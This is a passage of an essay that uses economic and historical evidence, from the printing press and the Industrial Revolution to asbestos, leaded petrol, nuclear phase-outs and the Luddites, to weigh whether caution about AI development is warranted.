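Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two thirds. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar looked for the economic effect by comparing cities. Those with a press before 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one. In a summary for VoxEU, he puts the advantage at 21 percentage points, when the average city grew by 30%.

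Dittmar has two reasons to doubt that printers simply moved to cities that were about to boom. First, the cities with early presses had not been growing any faster beforehand. Second, only a few men in Mainz knew how to cast movable type, so the technique spread outwards from there, and a city's distance from Mainz influenced how soon it got a press. Distance was unrelated to how fast cities had grown before printing, and when Dittmar used it to isolate the part of adoption that had nothing to do with a city's prospects, the effect of printing on growth was still large.

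He thinks the gains came mostly from what merchants learned. Printers sold hundreds of handbooks on arithmetic, bookkeeping and calculating interest, and ports, where such skills were most useful, gained the most. Books were heavy and spoiled in the damp, so the benefits stayed local. Insuring and carrying 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

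City growth is an imperfect measure of benefit, though. Dittmar notes that economists have found no economy-wide effect of printing on productivity or income per person. More people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew only by attracting migrants. The migrants presumably expected a better life, but many died sooner than they would have at home, and the places they left may have lost what the printing cities gained.

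The printing press first hurt the people who copied books by hand. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe of the 1470s, who complained that printers got drunk on their profits while writers lived like beasts in a stall. He also worried that cheap copies of Ovid would corrupt young girls.

He did not mention the worst harms, which came from religious wars. Martin Luther's followers used the press to spread his attack on the Church, and the economist Jared Rubin estimated in 2014 that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Whether the spread of Protestantism was good or bad depends on one's religion, but the wars that followed were terrible for both sides. They lasted, with long interruptions, about four generations, from the German Peasants' War of 1524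 to the end of the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Estimates of the German lands' population loss in the Thirty Years' War range from about 15% to more than a third.

Nobody can say what share of the deaths resulted from printing. It probably made Luther's revolt harder for the Church to contain as it had contained earlier ones. But religious wars also happened before there were any presses, as when followers of the preacher Jan Hus fought off several crusades in Bohemia between 1420 and 1431. Princes also fought over land and succession.

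We know more about the witch trials because historians can date both the books and the prosecutions. European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them, mostly women. People had believed in witches for centuries without hunting them on this scale. Doten‑Snitker and Pfaff (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, argue that printed manuals caused the change. The best known, the *Malleus maleficarum* of 1487, presented a theory that witches were conspiring with the devil and gave judges practical advice on interrogating and convicting them. Printers had published 14 editions by 1520.

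The study covers 553 cities between 1400 and 1679. Cities tended to begin witch trials after printers published witch-hunting manuals and after nearby cities began trials. Doten‑Snitker and Pfaff accounted for climate, the strength of the state and religious competition, which other historians have used to explain the hunts. Their data cannot rule out that printers were responding to existing demand. The theory of a satanic conspiracy also came before printing, though at first few people outside the clergy knew of it.

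Printing also helped to end the trials. In 1631 the Jesuit Friedrich Spee published a book explaining that torture would make anyone confess to witchcraft, and it went through several editions and translations. But that was 144 years after the *Malleus*. The episode shows that a technology can spread a harmful idea long before it spreads the correction, and that the people who benefit, such as merchants in port cities, need not be the ones who suffer. It would still be unreasonable to conclude that Europe should have banned the press.

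### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

Industrialisation is the revolution people most often compare with AI, and the one with the best data. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period, which lasted two generations, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending.

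Allen explains the pause with a model in which output *Y* depends on labour *L*, capital *K* and land *T*:

*Y* = *f*(*AL*, *K*, *T*),

where *A* measures technology. In the usual version of this model, people save a fixed share of all income. Allen instead made saving depend on income from property, since wage earners could save very little. New machines increase the demand for capital, which is scarce at first, so profits rise and wages lag behind. The owners invest their profits in more machines and buildings. Once there is enough capital to match the new technology, wages rise along with output. By Allen's figures the rate of profit went from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth.

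If the model is right, workers' low wages in 1820 in effect funded the prosperity of 1880. The model also suggests that taxing profits heavily to raise wages then might have delayed the recovery.

Other economic historians dispute much of this. Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, points out that Allen's own method gives a rise in output per worker of 39%, rather than 46%. He also thinks that Allen used the wrong prices to work out how national income was divided. Labour's share of national income is

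(*w* / *p*) / (*Y* / *L*),

where *w* is the average money wage and *p* is the price of what the country produces. Allen had to use the price of what workers buy, because nobody had yet compiled good figures for the other. The difference matters because Britain was producing ever cheaper cotton cloth while its workers spent most of their pay on food. From 1770 to 1840, Crafts finds, output per worker rose by 44%. Wages rose by 40% measured against the goods that Britain made, but by only 27% measured against the goods that workers bought.

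On these figures, labour's share hardly changed, at 61% in 1770 and 60% in 1860. The share of profits rose from 17% to 31%, and most of that increase came out of landowners' share. So the popular story that factory owners took the workers' part of the gains is probably wrong, though workers' living standards did rise more slowly than output.

How much more slowly wages grew than output per worker depends on whose wage figures one uses. Charles Feinstein's series is the most pessimistic and Gregory Clark's the most optimistic. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf produced another from the pay of people on annual contracts. Output per worker rose by about 39% in the same period.

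| Estimate, as given by Crafts | Rise in real pay, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein's wages and prices | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher estimates. But Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) make a serious argument in *Unreal wages?*. Most historians estimate annual income by multiplying a day's wage by 250 working days, although nobody knows how many days people worked. By comparing daily with annual pay, Humphries and Weisdorf infer that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution, so annual incomes rose more than daily wages did. But a man who goes from working 250 days a year to 310 at the same daily wage earns 24% more only because he works 24%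 more, and we should subtract the lost leisure before calling him better off.

The objectors' strongest point is that without industry, population growth would have pushed wages down. Britain's population grew about three times as fast after 1770 as before. In earlier centuries, more people on the same land had meant lower wages, and Crafts calculates that the extra population by 1820 would once have cut real wages by about 25%. Instead, they rose by about 12%. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, likewise attribute the pause to rapid population growth rather than to capitalists keeping the gains. If they are right, workers in 1820 were much better off than they would have been in an equally populous Britain without industry. The comparison slightly overstates industry's benefit, since factory jobs may have let couples marry younger and so contributed to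 the population growth.

An average also hides the people who lost most. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, which at first created work for handloom weavers. Their numbers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their pay peaked at 276 pence a week in 1805. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 a handloom weaver earned 75 pence a week, the same as in 1770. By 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left. Threshing machines similarly harmed farm labourers, who had relied on hand threshing for their winter income.

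Some of the people harmed by industrialisation do not appear in British wage series, so the debate over whether English wages rose by 12% or 46% leaves them out. Lancashire's mills bought most of their cotton from the American South, where the number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Indian weavers lost export markets to British cloth. Any judgement about whether industrialisation was right on balance has to count these people too.

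### Health in the towns

The evidence on health is gloomier than the evidence on wages. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in the large English cities outside London fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and did not clearly pass its old level until the 1870s. Life expectancy in Liverpool around 1841 was about 26 years, compared with 45 in rural Surrey. These averages are low mostly because many small children died, and most people who reached adulthood lived well past 26.

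Factories do not explain all of these deaths. One reader of the "not reassuring" essay observed that deaths had exceeded births in large cities since Roman times. The historian Romola Davenport argued in 2020 that deaths of young children also rose in much of the countryside in the 1830s and 1840s, probably because scarlet fever had become more dangerous. But factories drew people into towns faster than the towns built drains, and a family that moved from Surrey to Liverpool for higher wages took on a much greater risk that its children would die.

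Height records give some support to the pessimists. Army records suggest that British men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century were shorter than those born just before them, which is hard to explain if they were eating better. But the army took volunteers, and when civilian wages rise, tall and healthy men find better jobs, so the recruits get shorter even if the population doesn't. In a 2017 paper, Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argued that this could explain much of the apparent decline.

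If we date the bad period for health in the cities from about 1780 to 1870, it lasted three generations, one generation longer than Engels' pause. Life expectancy in England and Wales then rose from a little over 40 in the 1870s to close to 70 by the early 1950s, and is about 81 today.

### Could the winners have paid the losers?

Economists' standard test for changes that help some people and hurt others was proposed by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks in 1939. A change counts as an improvement if the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers in full and still be better off. A machine that earns its owner £100 and costs a weaver £40 passes the test even if the owner pays the weaver nothing.

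The power loom almost certainly passed. Restoring a weaver's pay from 75 pence a week to its 1805 peak would have taken another 201 pence a week. Doing this for all 240,000 handloom weavers of 1820, at 240 pence to the pound, would have cost about £200,000 a week, or £10.5 million a year. Britain's national income in 1830 was about £310 million, so this would have been 3% to 4% of it. This figure overstates what the weavers lost, because 1805 was an exceptionally good year, prices later fell, and many weavers found other work.

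The winners did not compensate the losers. In 1841, a royal commission on the handloom weavers rejected proposals to support their wages. The new poor law of 1834 had already made it harder for people out of work to get help outside the workhouse. Yet Parliament had compensated people for economic change before. When it abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it granted £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

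Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, has objected that the Kaldor–Hicks test is of little use. If the winners compensate the losers, everyone gains and we don't need the test. If they don't, the fact that they could have is little comfort to the losers. This objection bears directly on premise 3, because "right on balance" usually means that the total gains exceeded the total losses, and a person can accept that while thinking that the weavers suffered an injustice.

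Writers on AI sometimes use "compensation" in another sense. Transformer describes a "compensation effect", by which new technology eventually brings higher wages and new jobs for displaced workers. Niall Kishtainy explains the effect in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine that follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Machines displace workers from some tasks but also lead to new tasks that people do better, such as running a telephone exchange or designing software. Displacement dominated early in the Industrial Revolution, and the creation of new tasks grew stronger in the second half of the nineteenth century. This helped the children and grandchildren of weavers, but it came too late for a weaver who was 50 in 1830 to become an engineer.

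Compensation across generations is harder still. Nobody in the twentieth century could compensate a Neolithic farmer for bad teeth. Governments can partly solve the problem by borrowing, which lets people spend now and leaves richer taxpayers to repay the loan later. Britain had borrowed heavily to fight Napoleon, and in the 1820s it could have borrowed to support weavers or build sewers. Growth would have made the debt easier to bear.

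### How much of the gain came from restraint?

Britain regulated industry in the nineteenth century, although objectors often credit modern prosperity to letting technology develop freely. An act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children, and provided for inspectors to enforce the rules. An 1844 act required owners to fence off dangerous machinery, and in 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Public health acts followed in 1848 and 1875.

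These measures probably did little for wages. Allen argues that wages rose because capital had caught up with technology, and his model does not include laws about working hours. Removing a restriction also made workers better off. Bread became cheaper after Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain, in 1846.

The evidence on child labour is mixed. The economist Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that children's share of the textile workforce was already falling before the 1833 Factory Act, because better machines reduced the need for them and parents with higher incomes kept their children at home. He thought the law sped up a decline that would have happened anyway. Even if it brought the decline forward by only a few years, those years would have been most of a working childhood for the children concerned.

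Sanitation has the best claim. The physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a London water pump in 1854, and in the hot summer of 1858 the stench of the Thames became unbearable to members of Parliament. London then built a vast system of sewers. When cholera came back in 1866, it killed more than 5,000 people in the East End, almost the only part of the city that the new sewers did not yet serve. The contrast with the rest of the city is nearly a controlled experiment, though the immediate cause of the outbreak was contaminated water from one company.

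Estimates of the effect over longer periods vary widely. David Cutler and Grant Miller concluded in 2005 that clean water caused almost half of the decline in deaths in large American cities in the early twentieth century. In 2022 Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees reexamined the data and found a much smaller effect. Better food and housing, which required higher incomes, must explain some of the rest of the decline.

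Sanitation also depended on industry. London's sewers needed steam engines to pump the sewage and a rich city's taxes to fund them. A poorer Britain might have had cleaner air but no way to pay for drains. The restraints didn't create the wealth, but they turned a good deal of it into longer lives without stopping industry. That is evidence against the stronger form of premise 3, that freedom worked better than conditions would have. If Manchester had built its sewers in 1820 instead of decades later, it is hard to see what Britain would have lost that could outweigh the children's lives saved.

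An objector can answer that Parliament acted on experience. Nobody in 1780 knew that dirty water spread cholera, which did not reach Britain until 1831, and rules written in ignorance might have banned the wrong things. This is a good argument against detailed early regulation. It is a weaker argument against rules about dangers people had already noticed, such as unfenced machines, and against collecting information, which would have helped people find other dangers sooner.

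### Is the history reassuring?

The title of the "not reassuring" essay answers people who call AI a normal technology to calm others. The essay argues that the biggest changes in production and organisation usually hurt most of the people who lived through them, and helped only later generations. Besides farming and industry, it cites writing, which first helped palaces and tax collectors, and iron, which made better weapons as well as better ploughs. It acknowledges exceptions such as vaccines, refrigerators and bicycles, which helped people directly, whereas technologies that change how people produce and organise tend first to benefit whoever already has power.

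In several of these cases the early effects were good and the harm came later. Farming brought more food before it brought crowding and disease, and early textile machines created work for handloom weavers before later ones took it away. If AI follows the same pattern, its modest effect on employment so far is weak evidence about what comes next.

The essay concludes more than its evidence supports. The writer began with farming and industry in mind, and got the wider list by asking ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in human history. The writer then asked what effect each had in the near term. When the answer left out the harms, the writer asked whether there was a plausible case that each had at first been bad for most of the people affected, which the essay calls a leading question. Some of the facts are also doubtful. The essay says that over a third of the British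 population worked in factories in 1840, but according to Crafts, textiles, metals and machine-making together made up only 13.4% of employment in 1851, and many industrial workers were still in traditional trades. A reader objected that electricity and the telephone spread fairly smoothly and helped people as soon as they were connected. The writer partly conceded the point about electricity, an important exception because objectors often compare AI with it.

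In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, a post from a technology think tank, Robert Atkinson (2025) says that the story of a fifty-year wait for higher wages is contested at best. It is contested, as the range from 12% to 46.5% shows. He adds that the steam engine did little for productivity in this period, so there were few gains for anyone to capture. Crafts's figures support him, since steam added only about 0.02% a year to output per worker between 1800 and 1830. But this weakens a common argument against caution. If steam contributed so little before 1830, stricter rules on boilers and mills in those years would have reduced output only slightly, unless they had also stopped engineers from making the small improvements that raised productivity later.

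The objectors' main reply is that, whatever these details, the long-run gains are so large that the transition hardly matters. Suppose Engels' pause had been far worse than anyone claims and had cut workers' incomes by 20% for 60 years. The loss would add up to 12 years' income. Atkinson says median wages have since risen at least fifteenfold, so a single year at modern wages brings a gain of at least 14 years' income at the old level, which is more than the whole loss. Extra money matters less to the rich than to the poor. If we allow for this by assuming that each doubling of income is worth the same, the modern gains take about five years to make up the loss, which is still very short compared with the more than a century that people have enjoyed them.

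This is a convincing reason to prefer industrialisation to none at all. It counts for less against caution, because it depends on there being a long run. Anyone who thinks the later benefits far outweighed two bad generations must also think that losing the whole future would be enormously worse than two bad generations. Taking the long view makes the harm of the transition relatively small, but it also makes *L*, the loss from a catastrophe in the earlier inequality, very large. It raises *D* too, though mainly for a permanent ban.

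The bad stretch could be much shorter this time. The essay notes that it lasted about 10,000 years for farming and about 100 for industry, and guesses that for AI it might be a single dreadful year. The writer offers odds of two to one that, if superintelligence leads to a fairly good future by 2040, people will widely agree that AI did more harm than good for a time. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the essay admits how few they are. A shorter transition would also not necessarily be milder. Kishtainy is hopeful because governments now have tools for steering technology that they lacked in 1800, provided that they find the political will to use them. Those tools developed slowly in Britain, where Parliament passed its first act to protect children in cotton mills in 1802 but did not appoint professional inspectors to enforce such rules until 1833.

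## What happened when warnings were heeded and when they were ignored

Britain waited decades too long to build sewers in its factory towns, but governments have also made the opposite mistake and restricted technologies that did little harm. We can compare the two mistakes by asking whether each past warning was sound and whether anyone acted on it, though few cases fit these categories neatly. Clear false alarms, in which a warning led to restrictions on something later found to be harmless, are rare because most of the technologies people argue about have done at least some harm. Governments more often act on warnings that are partly true but exaggerated.

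### Overstated warnings that governments acted on

Nuclear power is Hanson's example of a blocked technology, and economists have estimated what blocking it cost Germany. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German government closed about half of the country's nuclear capacity, and it shut the last three reactors in April 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis and two colleagues (2022) trained a computer model on data from German power plants to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced every hour after 2011 if the reactors had stayed open, and compared this with what happened. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because coal smoke shortens lives.

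An earlier, 2019 version of the study estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year, but it also gave a higher total cost, so the true number may be lower. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) estimates 24,000 premature deaths, or about 1,600 a year since 2011, but WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power. In 2005, a group of UN agencies predicted that radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl accident would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. At 1,100 deaths a year, Germany's extra coal smoke would have killed more people than that in four years.

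Jarvis concludes that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. Yet 81% of Germans supported the closures in 2015. In *Out of phase*, his co-author Deschenes (2022) suggests that people remember nuclear accidents vividly, whereas a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular coal plant.

Estimates for the whole world are much less certain. A preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that the growth of nuclear power slowed sharply after Chernobyl, especially in democracies. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, they estimate that the accident led countries to build 389 fewer plants, and that people in democracies lost more than 318 million years of life to dirtier air. These figures assume that construction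 would otherwise have followed its earlier trend, but fear probably explains only part of the decline. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned nuclear plants by late 1975, more than three years before the country's worst reactor accident, at Three Mile Island. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

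It is also unclear how far a technology must fall short of its potential before we call it blocked. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that the United States alone has 94 working reactors. Someone replied that nuclear power's potential had been vastly larger, and the reader answered that trains, antibiotics and computers could also have spread much faster than they did.

People often cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 as an example of a foolish restriction. It limited steam-powered road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the law for traction engines, which weighed many tons, damaged roads and frightened horses, but it also covered the first motor cars. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878 and exempted light vehicles from most of the rules in 1896.

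The harm this did is hard to measure. In 1903, seven years after the reform, French companies made about 30,000 cars and British companies about 9,400, so the law may have kept Britain from taking an early lead. But German companies made only about 6,900, although Karl Benz had patented his motor car in Germany in 1886. Fast vehicles were also as dangerous as people had feared. Parliament abolished the speed limit for cars in 1930, but more than 7,000 people a year were dying on the roads, and in 1935 a limit of 30 miles an hour came into force in towns.

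The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between 1998 and 2004. Critics feared that the crops would harm people's health and spread their altered genes to wild plants. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no good evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim analyzed 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average. European farmers missed some of these gains, although European shoppers still had plenty to eat.

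The harm may have been greater in poor countries. Scientists developed Golden Rice to supply vitamin A, because a lack of it blinds and kills children. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that delays in approving the rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over a decade. Their calculation assumes that the rice was ready to plant. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that it was not, because breeders were still struggling to develop varieties with good yields. If so, breeding problems caused most of the early delay, not regulation. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow the rice in 2021, but a court there stopped them in 2024.

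### Sound warnings that governments ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the sharp dust was injuring workers. Britain began to regulate the dust in 1931 and did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Owners wanted asbestos because it was cheap and did not burn, and the cancers it causes usually appear decades after a person breathes it in.

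By 1965 scientists had good reason to suspect, but had not proved, that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. A Dutch study estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos that year instead of in 1993, it would have avoided about 34,000 deaths and illnesses and €19 billion in clean-up and compensation costs. The estimate covers one fairly small country, and it shows how much harm waiting for proof can do when a disease develops slowly.

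With leaded petrol, the decision came sooner after the warning. American companies began to sell it in 1923 because its lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers who handled the compound at a New Jersey refinery went mad and died. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee chosen by the US Surgeon General investigated.

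The committee examined 252 people, including drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that harm might take longer to appear and asked for more research. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next 40 years the lead and car industries paid for most of that research. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles only in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021. In a 2022 study in PNAS, Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that lead from petrol had lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by 824 million points, an average of more than two per person.

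How much harm a restriction does depends heavily on what people use instead. The engineers who chose to add lead to petrol knew that alcohol would also stop engine knock, so a ban on lead would mainly have sacrificed some money and convenience. Germany's coal plants were a much worse substitute for its reactors. For the most important uses of AI, such as finding new medicines, the substitute is slower work by people.

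### Sound warnings that governments acted on

Thalidomide, a sedative that many doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of safety poor and kept asking for more. Her first specific worry was nerve damage in adults, and she later asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961, while she was still waiting for good answers, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs.

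Thalidomide harmed at least 10,000 babies worldwide. In Britain, where doctors prescribed it from 1958 to 1961, it harmed about 2,000. The United States had more than three times as many people, so similar use there might have harmed about 7,000. The actual number was 17, and those cases occurred because the company had already given doctors samples and some mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

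This case poses a problem for Hanson's demand for concrete reasons to expect unusual harm, because Kelsey did not foresee the danger that made her famous. She relied on one suspicious sign and a general rule that a company must show that its drug is safe. An objector could answer that the same rule has delayed many harmless drugs, and that we can't tell from thalidomide alone whether the rule prevents more deaths than it causes.

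When companies introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s, the chemicals seemed safer than the poisonous gases they replaced in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production by the late 1990s. They soon strengthened it into a full ban, which applied to rich countries from 1996.

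The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. These figures depend on very long-range forecasts, but even a small fraction of the benefit would far exceed the cost of changing refrigerators.

The Montreal Protocol on CFCs is the best precedent for a worldwide limit on a technology, and governments signed it before scientists had fully explained the ozone hole. But CFCs were much easier to give up than AI would be. A small number of chemical companies made most of them, and the same companies could sell the replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and later paid poorer countries to switch. Scientists could also detect violations. In 2018 they found from air samples that someone was still producing a banned CFC. They traced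 much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, although large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide.

### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites, whose name now means people who hate new technology, were textile workers who broke machinery in the English Midlands and north from 1811. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* notes that they also drew up petitions, held protests, and wrote to officials and factory owners. Most of them had spent years learning a trade, and employers were using machines to replace them and push down wages.

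In Nottinghamshire the dispute was mainly about pay. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces a letter from February 1812 in which a local magistrate explained how the trouble began. In many places a fifth of the knitters had no work, so some hosiers, the merchants who sold the stockings, could hire people at reduced rates and undersell their rivals. The frame-breakers mostly attacked these hosiers' frames and the new wide frames that sped up the work. They seldom touched other property, and after one raid they returned some cloth that one of them had taken.

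The Luddites also wanted minimum wages and limits on hiring workers who had not served an apprenticeship, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, which calls the movement "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament had made ordinary bargaining illegal by banning trade unions in 1799, and had rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808.

In Yorkshire, the machines themselves were the main threat. Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, were skilled and well paid, and a new frame could do much of their work. The historian E. P. Thompson cites a count from 1817 in which 1,170 of Yorkshire's 3,378 croppers were out of work and another 1,445 worked only part-time. A post-war slump was partly to blame, but the croppers had been right that their trade was in decline.

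The government responded with force. In February 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The government also sent about 12,000 soldiers, according to Transformer, although there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. History Revealed's *Your guide to the Luddite movement* reports that three of them had killed a mill owner. The movement faded by 1816 as the economy improved.

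The Luddites were therefore right about what would happen to them, and the government ignored their warning. The warning was still a poor reason to ban the machines, because cheaper cloth helped far more people than the machines hurt. A Manchester handbill signed "An Old Weaver" made this argument in 1812: "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?" One answer is that the few had a right to some of the benefit. Minimum wages or payments to displaced croppers would have addressed much of their complaint without stopping the machines.

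### Why people resist

Calestous Juma, a scholar of innovation at Harvard, studied almost 600 years of resistance to new technologies in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). His cases include coffee, printing in the Ottoman Empire, margarine, refrigeration, recorded music and GM crops. He argues that people oppose a technology because they expect to lose something, such as income, power or their sense of who they are, and seldom just because it is new. Opposition is strongest when the benefits seem likely to go to a few people and the risks to everyone else.

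American dairy farmers, for example, claimed that margarine was unhealthy and deceived customers. Congress taxed it from 1886 to 1950, and a few states required sellers to dye it pink. The farmers were mainly concerned about the price of butter. Many later brands did turn out to be bad for the heart, because they contained artificially hardened oils, which manufacturers began using decades after the campaign started. Opponents of nuclear power also had allies with a commercial interest. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, donations from fossil fuel interests to members of Congress became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power.

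Juma's account fits the Luddites much better than Hanson's suggestion that people fear any clearly foreseen change, but it does not show which warnings are true. Dairy farmers had an interest in exaggerating the danger of margarine, and asbestos companies in denying that of asbestos. With AI, people have interests on both sides. Lawyers and writers may lose their livelihoods, and Transformer notes that such professionals have far more political influence than textile workers had in 1812. But those calling for a slowdown also include heads and employees of AI companies who would probably earn more if development continued at full speed. They may have mixed motives, since rules could burden smaller rivals more, but fear of losing income does not explain their position.

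### How often were the alarms false?

If false alarms were common, governments would have a reason to discount new warnings. For a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report on early warnings, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched books, articles and websites for cases that somebody had called a false alarm or overregulation, and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 such cases, most of which came from a handful of critics of regulation.

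Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and finally for individual studies. Their verdicts add up as follows.

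| Verdict by Hansen and Tickner | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The critics' list of false alarms included some hazards that were clearly real, such as the destruction of the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The review is good evidence that people who complain about false alarms often get their examples wrong.

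The 88 cases are much weaker evidence that false alarms are rare. They are not a random sample of warnings, so four out of 88 is not an error rate. The two conditions also make it very hard for a case to qualify as a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer, so a harmless chemical can stay in the "uncertain" category forever. If half of the 32 cases in that category are harmless, and governments acted on them, the number of false alarms rises from four to 20.

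Some of Hansen and Tickner's other verdicts are generous to those who raised the alarm. They count the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though most food regulators consider it safe at normal levels. They reasonably count acid rain as real because it had damaged some sensitive forests, but a rule against a real risk can still be too strict. They do not accept nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because the halt in American construction was never official policy. Germany's phase-out was official, and it may have killed more people than all four of the cases they do accept as false alarms combined.

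Critics could also object that the reviewers favoured precaution from the start. Their chapter appeared in a report that recommends wider use of the precautionary principle. Another chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, attributes much of the opposition to "vested interests". The Nature Institute quotes the report as saying that early signs of harm from GM crops were "just emerging". Three years later, the National Academies did not confirm that suspicion. Hansen and Tickner admit that their categories involve judgement, and they published the whole list so that others could repeat the exercise. Even after reclassifying a dozen cases, a reader would still find that many of the alarms were justified.

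Of the four genuine false alarms, only the FDA's slowness to allow food irradiation, which kills germs, resembles what objectors fear. In two others, the government used more technology because it was worried. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it wrongly expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before, and in 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. The fourth involved the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. The government required warning labels on it from 1977, but people could go on buying it.

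Acting on a warning can also be sensible even when it turns out to be a false alarm. The swine flu programme cost about $225 million, including lawsuits over a rare nerve disease that some vaccinated people developed. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion and killed 33,000 people. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 6%. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu returned, which would have avoided most of the harm. Officials rejected this because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long.

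### Committees that held a technology back and then allowed it

In *This time is always different*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says we have not seen a committee with the power to wait until a change seems good and then allow it. He says such bodies have "typically just blocked change indefinitely".

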